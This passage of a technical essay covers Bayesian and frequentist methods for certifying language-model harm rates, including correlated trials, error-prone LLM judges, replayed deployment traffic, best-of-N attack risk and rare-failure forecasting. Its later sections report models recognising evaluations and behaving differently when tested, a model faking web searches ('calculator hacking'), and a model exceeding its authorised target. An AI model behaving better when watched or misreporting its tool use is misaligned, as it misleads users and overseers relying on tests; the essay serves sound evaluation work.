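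Using this layout to certify a harm rate would give the prior too much influence. With 100 prompts, a separate flat prior on each amounts to a strong belief that the average harm rate is near 50%. If each prompt returns five clean answers, each posterior is Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 14%, so the average over all the prompts is also about 14%. For T = 1%, the verdict would be "unacceptable" even though all 500 trials were clean. Reaching "acceptable" would take roughly 115 clean answers per prompt, or 11,500 in all.

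A *hierarchical model* accounts for correlation between answers to the same prompt by treating the prompts as a sample from a population. Each prompt's harm rate is drawn from a distribution, such as Beta(a, b), whose parameters are also unknown. The tester puts priors on the population's mean μ and its spread, then updates all the estimates together. Harmless answers to 99 prompts therefore lower the estimated harm rate for the hundredth. The posterior-mass rule applies to μ, the harm rate of the prompt source. The spread determines the correlation between answers to the same prompt, which is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1) for the Beta distribution.

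How the harmful outputs are spread across families then matters as well as their number. Five harmful outputs from five different families suggest a small ρ, while five from one family suggest a large ρ and mean that the tester has in effect found one bad family out of 50. A clean test contains no such pattern, and strong correlation makes a clean result more likely at a given harm rate. At ρ = 0.5, a model with a 1% harm rate would give a clean result on the 50 families 23% of the time, against 0.7% with independent trials. The verdict after a clean test therefore depends on the prior for ρ. It would help to estimate ρ beforehand from a weaker model that produces enough harmful outputs to show how they cluster.

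The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a software package that fits hierarchical models of this kind to language-model evaluations, in which answers are grouped by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain. The institute tried it on public capability benchmarks, not on harm rates. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, language models nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. A statistical model that allowed for this extra variation fitted the results better than one that assumed ordinary binomial counts. When the institute compared two language models, the hierarchical analysis found no meaningful difference in some cases where a standard t-test had found a significant one.

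Testers also have to decide which harm rate to measure. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated sampling can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as the tester likes, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the benchmark holds only a sample of the possible questions. Suppose a tester knew for certain that one prompt in a random sample of 100 always produces harm and the others never do. The benchmark harm rate would be exactly 1%, but with a flat prior, the upper 95% bound on the share of prompts that always produce harm in the wider population would still be about 4.6%.

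NIST used a generalized linear mixed model, which is a hierarchical method, to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. One set of models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a task of spotting invalid logic. On the table task, the models answered each question consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question than on the logic task, so the two tasks had different values of ρ.

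### If the tester only suspects correlation

Sometimes nobody knows whether the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extend the search for the worst prior to cover that doubt. In their model, a program fails with probability x on each test, and a failure follows a failure with probability λ. Independence means λ = x. The probability of n clean tests is

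(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

When λ = 1, every trial in a test has the same outcome. The formula then reduces to 1 − x, so a program that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of showing no failures, however long the test is.

The assessor gives a full prior for x but states only a probability that tests are positively correlated and another that they are negatively correlated. The method then allocates those probabilities in the way that least supports the claim. Salako and Zhao applied it to a British nuclear plant's protection system, with a target failure rate of at most one in 10,000 and a 5% probability for each kind of correlation. The worst-case confidence at first rose with each clean test, almost as fast as under independence, but then peaked and fell towards zero. They prove that this happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any probability at all. Doubts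 about negative correlation made no visible difference.

A simplified example with the numbers used earlier shows why. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a model's harm rate is 0.1% and puts the remaining 10% on a rate of 1%. If trials are independent, 83 clean trials are enough for 95% confidence that the rate is 0.1%. Now suppose the tester splits the 10% equally between a 1% model with independent trials and a 1% model whose trials all have the same outcome.

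| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are independent | Confidence with the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 220 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 47% |

The confidence never reaches 95%. After 3,000 trials, even a model with a 0.1% harm rate would probably have produced a harmful output, so a perfect record starts to suggest a problem with the test. The prompts may be too easy or, as Salako and Zhao note, the mechanism that detects failures may be broken.

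Salako and Zhao's (2022) follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allows for failures and finds that a clean record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. In the simplified example, one isolated harmful output in 1,000 trials rules out the possibility that all trials end alike, which raises confidence from 87% to over 99.9%. The paper also finds that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence.

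These worst cases are extreme, since hardly anyone believes that a language model's answers to different prompts must be either all harmful or all harmless. They are still a reason to take an easy precaution, which is to mix some answers known to be harmful into those the judge sees and check that it catches them.

### What a fallible judge does to the count

Let s be the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The probability that it flags a trial is then

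sθ + f(1 − θ)

A judge with sensitivity s = 70% and no false alarms flags only 0.7% of outputs from a model with a 1% harm rate. Certifying a 1% limit with no flagged outputs then takes 426 trials instead of 298, a tolerable increase by a factor of about 1/0.7.

False alarms affect the result far more. If f is 1%, the judge flags a harmless model as often as a perfect judge would flag a model with a 1% harm rate, so the harmless model would pass the 500-trial test only about 4% of the time.

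If the tester knows s and f, the remedy is to move the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the question of whether θ is below T into the question of whether the flagged rate is below

T′ = f + (s − f)T

With T = 1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the new threshold is 1.89%. The test now has to distinguish that rate from the 1% flagged rate of a harmless model. By the earlier planning approximation, a harmless model needs about 1,200 trials for an 80% chance of passing. A model whose true harm rate is half the limit needs about 5,300, compared with 2,000 under a perfect judge.

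### How often safety judges err

Several recent papers checked their automated judges against human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), on making audio models refuse harmful requests, checked its judge on 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 375 answers. It flagged 12 of 135 safe answers and missed 19 of 240 unsafe ones.

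*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 answers. Calculated separately for safe and unsafe answers, using the paper's other figures, each error rate is about 13%.

| Judge check | Safe answers flagged (f) | Harmful answers missed (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | 37.9% | 16.4% |
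| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* | 8.9% | 7.9% |

Even the lowest false-alarm rate among these judges is nearly nine times a 1% limit on the harm rate. With that judge, a harmless model would need about 7,600 trials to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming the tester knew both of the judge's error rates exactly.

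The split-image paper concludes that its judge slightly understates how often attacks succeed. That is true for its sample, in which 64% of answers were unsafe, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true harm rate. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel when about 53% of answers are harmful. Below that rate, where any model that someone would want to certify falls, the judge overstates the harm rate.

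These samples probably exaggerate f for a well-behaved model, because they contain many answers to successful or half-successful attacks, and a judge is less likely to flag a plain refusal. So f depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. By its counts, people rated 5,205 of them harmless, although the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. Four other judges scored little better than chance on a balanced subset. On unmodified harmful requests, one of them was 45% accurate for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for answers from Gemma-27B.

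The subset contains only answers that had fooled or convinced the first judge, so "near chance" describes accuracy on hard cases, not on a whole test. The shifts between models and attacks matter more for certification, because they make it unsafe for a tester to take s and f from someone else's validation. Polling several judges doesn't fix this, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), one judge's only errors on 97 answers were five false alarms, while another applied a stricter standard for harm and so missed ten answers that people had marked as compliant.

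### Putting the judge's errors into the posterior

In practice s and f are unknown, and the tester estimates them from outputs that people have labelled by hand. A Bayesian calculation takes four steps:

1. From the hand-labelled harmful outputs, compute a beta posterior for s. If the judge caught 90 of 100 and the prior is flat, this is Beta(91, 11).
2. Do the same for f with the hand-labelled safe outputs.
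3. For each candidate θ, work out the probability of the observed number of flags, averaged over the plausible values of s and f.
4. Multiply by the prior for θ, rescale, and read off the posterior mass below T.

Lee and colleagues do the frequentist equivalent. They estimate θ as (flagged share − f) / (s − f), a formula from 1978, and widen the interval to cover the uncertainty in all three numbers. If the flagged share is lower than f, the estimate is negative and they set it to zero. In the Bayesian version, the prior rules out negative rates. Either way, the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

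For rare harms, uncertainty about s has little effect on the number of trials needed. With Beta(91, 11) for s and no false alarms, a clean result needs about 335 trials, only four more than if the tester knew that s was exactly 90%. If the tester had just ten hand-labelled harmful outputs and the judge caught nine, the number would still be about 375.

Uncertainty about f matters a great deal, as the pass mark of Feng and colleagues shows. To hold false acceptances to about 5%, they certify a model only if its flagged share is below

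T′ − 1.645 √[T′(1 − T′)/n + T² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − T)² f(1 − f)/n₀]

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hand-labelled harmful and safe outputs. At T = 1%, the formula gives the variance of the estimate of f 9,801 times the weight of the variance of the estimate of s. With f = 1%, s = 90% and 330 hand-labelled safe outputs, the allowance for f alone uses up the whole gap between 1% and 1.89%. A harmless model would then pass only about half the time, no matter how many outputs the judge scored. Yet 298 of those hand labels, all of them "safe", would have certified the model with no judge at all.

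Feng and colleagues also derive when a judge beats the hand labels alone. If the limit is 1%, the model's true harm rate is 0.5%, and the judge has s = 90%, then f has to be below about 0.2% for the judge to help. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, where judges are much more useful, and they warn that their normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

Epidemiologists met the same problem in 2020, when a Stanford team tested people in Santa Clara County for past coronavirus infection. The team found that 1.5% were positive and gave a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.8% for the infection rate. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) gives 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allows the test's error rates to vary between laboratories. With a limit of 2%, the first interval would give a verdict of "acceptable" and the second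 "undecided". *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) recommends a hierarchical model for that variation. A red-team tester could do the same, with a separate f for each type of prompt.

Correlation and judge error can also occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounted for both when a language model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. It resampled whole papers at random to preserve the clustering, and redrew the judge's error rates each time. The same procedure would work for prompt families, but if no outputs were flagged, it would understate the uncertainty, because every resample would also have no flagged outputs.

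### Reading the flagged outputs

For low limits, a simpler way to deal with false alarms is to have people read every output that the judge flags. With the split-image judge's error rates, a harmless model would then need about 324 trials for a 1% limit instead of 7,600, and people would have to read about 29 flagged answers. The judge would still miss some harms, and these misses can cluster. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the judge mostly missed subtle harms. If a judge misses one kind of harm every time, a clean result gives no evidence about that kind, and an average detection rate of 90% doesn't reveal the problem.

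People make mistakes too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automated judges disagreed. Even after the raters settled their differences, 108 answers remained ambiguous. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in human labels distort the estimates of s and f. A tester can correct for these errors only by knowing the human error rates and assuming that people and the judge err independently. That assumption is doubtful for borderline answers, which are hard for both. The tester can avoid part of the problem by writing a detailed standard for harm.

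At T = 1%, people can read all 298 outputs, so a judge is probably not worth the trouble. At T = 0.1% they would have to read about 3,000, and at 0.01% about 30,000, so a judge is hard to avoid. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, found that a single detailed rubric beat more elaborate ways of prompting a judge on four benchmarks, one of them about harmful requests, and that such judges cost over a thousand times less than non-expert graders. They still advise checking a judge against experts before using it. For certification, most of that checking should be done on a random sample of the outputs the judge passed as safe, since people will read the flagged ones anyway.

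## What does an "acceptable" verdict say about harm in real use?

Even with independent trials and a faultless judge, an "acceptable" verdict applies only to the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled. The harm rate in real use may differ because users send other requests, some try the same request many times, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

### Test prompts and real requests

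Kaur argues that a clean result on one source of prompts puts no limit on harm under another. Suppose a model always answers one kind of request harmfully, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 90% of what users ask. A test of 500 prompts would find no harmful answers 95% of the time, yet the harm rate in use would be 90%. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the two sources are related.

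One assumption that would link the test to real use is that no kind of request is more than, say, ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the test rate, so a certificate that the test rate is below 0.1% supports a limit of 1% in use. Another is that the model does harm only on requests like the test prompts. If 1% of real requests are like that, a harm rate of 1% in the test implies a rate of 0.01% in use. This second assumption is doubtful for harms such as bad medical advice, which ordinary questions can bring out.

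Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to see how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. The comparison used two measures of text similarity, one based on word frequencies and one on a neural network's representation of meaning. On both measures, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 for similarity to one another and about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries.

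The real queries are ordinary ones, and a set of harmful requests should look different from them, so the gap does not show that the benchmarks are poor guides to misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic, so nobody can yet say how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Kaur would rather see someone build such a collection than enlarge the existing benchmarks. Meanwhile, a tester can hold back whole families of attack and report how much worse the model does on them.

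### Replaying real conversations

A developer can shrink the mismatch by sampling test prompts from earlier traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes de-identified ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the released model will misbehave.

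After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a log scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it did better for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

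The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. With a limit of 10 per 100,000, a large enough simulation would have returned "acceptable" for a model whose actual rate was three and a half times the limit. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked.

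A tester could apply the posterior-mass rule to replayed conversations and certify a harm rate under conditions close to real use. To allow for fivefold forecast errors, the tester could certify that the harm rate is below T/5 instead of T, which takes five times as many trials. Outsiders rarely have access to such conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

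### When the attacker adapts

Replayed conversations leave out attackers who adjust to the model's answers. A whole campaign by such an attacker counts as one trial, and Kaur wants any second campaign to use a different operator or random seed.

If an expert runs three campaigns of 100 messages each and gets nothing harmful, counting every message as a trial would certify a harm rate below 1%. The correct count is three trials, one per campaign, which puts 95% of a flat-prior posterior below 53%. The rate being estimated is then the chance that a campaign succeeds. Kaur considers this miscount the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the arithmetic in their own favour.

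A failed campaign is evidence of safety only if the same procedure would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur therefore asks for a *positive control*, a reference model that testers know has the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

Suppose a procedure succeeds against all five unsafe reference models it is tested on. With a flat prior, the next campaign against such a model has a 1 in 7 chance of failing. If the procedure would also succeed against 10% of safe models, a failure against the model under test multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about six (0.9 divided by 1/7). Without the reference models, a flat prior gives a campaign against an unsafe model a 1 in 2 chance of failing, so the same failure multiplies the odds by less than two (0.9 divided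 by 1/2).

Repeating a campaign helps only a little if it succeeds almost as often against safe models as against unsafe ones. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row shift the odds toward safety 7.6-fold. A single failure would shift them 9-fold if the rates were 90% and 10%. The success rate against safe models is harder to measure, but a tester can use an upper bound on it, which understates the evidence for safety.

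### What an attack success rate measures

Many red-team studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities, a condition the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its quantity accurately.

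Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% against Llama 2 13B and another scored 31%. The higher figure effectively counted a request as a success if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while the lower one used a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time works at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plainly worded requests from the smaller Llama 2 7B, at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, with a different judge.

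Measurement can fail even when the quantities match. In another example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates average 60% for one model and 46% for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Some prompts labelled harmful are also harmless. Of ten prompts about political activities in one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly asked for a violation of OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not ask for a violation.

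A harm-rate threshold of 1% per answer is very different from one of 1% per request after 392 tries, so a certificate has to include the number of attempts allowed per trial.

### From a rate to a number of harms

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a million requests like those in the test would produce 1,000 harmful outputs on average. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful output.

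The posterior gives a forecast that doesn't require a fixed rate. After n clean trials and with a flat prior, the chance that the next m requests are all harmless is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After the 2,994 clean trials that certify a limit of 0.1%, the chance that the next 1,000 answers are all harmless is 75%, and the chance that the next million all are is 0.3%. After a clean test of any length n, the chance of getting through the next n + 1 real requests without harm is exactly one half.

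These figures treat every attempt as a fresh draw from the prompt source. Repeating one request is different, because some requests succeed far more often than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. Here the beta curve describes real differences between requests and not a tester's beliefs. For large N, the share of requests that yield at least one harmful output in N attempts is approximately

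1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The larger α is, the faster the share approaches 100%. (The paper says the opposite in one passage, but the formula is clear.)

The table compares two models with an average harm rate of 0.1%. Every request has that rate in the first model, while in the second the rate varies across requests following Beta(0.1, 99.9), which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01 between answers to the same request. The figures come from the exact version of the formula.

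| Attempts per request | Share that succeed at least once, equal rates | Share that succeed at least once, varying rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% |

Both models produce the same number of harmful outputs on average, but the second model's come from fewer requests. The lower figures apply only to someone who keeps repeating one request. Someone who draws a new request from the same source for each attempt still has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts with either model. A certificate for the average rate therefore doesn't determine how likely someone is to succeed by repeating one request.

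Feng and colleagues tested their model on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a calculation that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, so that a request with no success in 100 attempts can never succeed. They extrapolated only tenfold, in settings where more than 70% of requests eventually succeeded. They also warn that α and β depend on the chosen set of requests.

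### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Larger samples don't solve the problem for the rarest harms. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that OpenAI's method loses resolution as events become rarer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before any occur. They use the *elicitation probability* p of each query, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that has never produced harm can still have a p of 0.1% or 5%, and a plain count of harmful outputs can't tell these apart. The forecast takes four steps:

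1. Estimate p for each of a few hundred test queries, by repeated sampling or from the model's own output probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of n, where one query in n scores at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

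Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the points fall on a line. Jones and colleagues extend the line to forecast the highest p among n queries, the share of queries with p above a cutoff, and the chance of at least one harmful output if each query gets one answer.

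They tested the method mainly by asking several Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Across all the forecasts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

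The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it addresses scale but not the mismatch Kaur describes. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to one day of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages would take more than six. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, so a tester can't turn one into a verdict. They could still show that a clean model has several near misses, which would be a good reason to test further.

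Follow-up work has mostly improved the forecast's inputs. Angell and colleagues combined their more efficient estimates of p with the same theory. They used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased harmful queries for evaluation and the rest to simulate deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more precise single-query estimates in the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method to agents and trains them so that a small set of new tasks predicts their worst cases.

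### Models that recognise a test

Certificates and forecasts both rely on a model treating a test like real use, but models can often tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, where 50% is guessing. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It classified replayed conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones.

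A model that recognises a test when asked may not have noticed it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Models also don't always mention that they have noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A tester who searches transcripts for such remarks can therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises a test.

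Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little causal effect in open-weight reasoning models and another that found recognition raised Kimi K2.5's refusals on a safety benchmark. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew their answers, telling models in each prompt that their behaviour was being tested greatly reduced the measured bias for almost all of them. Recognition may also make a model behave worse in a simulation, because it infers that nothing there has consequences.

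If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test underestimates its real harm rate, much as it would if the judge missed some harm. Suppose a model recognises a share d of test prompts and is harmless on those, but does harm at its usual rate θ on the rest. The test then measures (1 − d)θ, so a certificate for a threshold T supports only a limit of T/(1 − d) on the real rate. For a 1% certificate, that limit is 1.8% if d is 45.5%, and 91% if d is 98.9%. These are worst cases, because a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. If d is 100%, every trial is harmless whatever θ is, so running more trials doesn't help.

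OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The older model serves as a positive control, since a model with its failure rate would pass ten independent cases in a row only 0.14% of the time. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

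As partial remedies, testers can draw prompts from real conversations and, as Li and colleagues recommend, report how easily models recognise each test. They can also run the same prompts with and without a note announcing a test. A lower harm rate with the note would show that the model's behaviour depends on being tested. Finding no difference would be weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

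### After release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replayed conversations as one signal alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming. Once the model is in use, data from monitoring can replace the assumption that links test prompts to real ones.

Suppose T is 0.1% and a developer checks 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a week with a judge that makes no mistakes. If the true harm rate were exactly T, about ten of them would contain harm. Finding sixteen or more would put the Clopper-Pearson lower bound above T, and the verdict would be "unacceptable". If the true rate had doubled to 0.2%, one week's sample would lead to that verdict 84% of the time. A developer who repeats the check every week needs a confidence sequence or a stricter cutoff, because each check is another look at the data.

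Such counts cover only harms that someone has thought to define. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, and looks for them by having reasoning models study how users respond.

A verdict should lapse when the system it covers changes, whether in its weights, system prompt, filters or tools. It probably also needs an expiry date, because users' requests change over time. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates and other adjustments may explain part of this.

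New evidence can also weaken a judgement about a model family. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", a change discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A certificate should therefore name the events that would reopen it, such as a confirmed harmful output of a kind the test prompts didn't cover.
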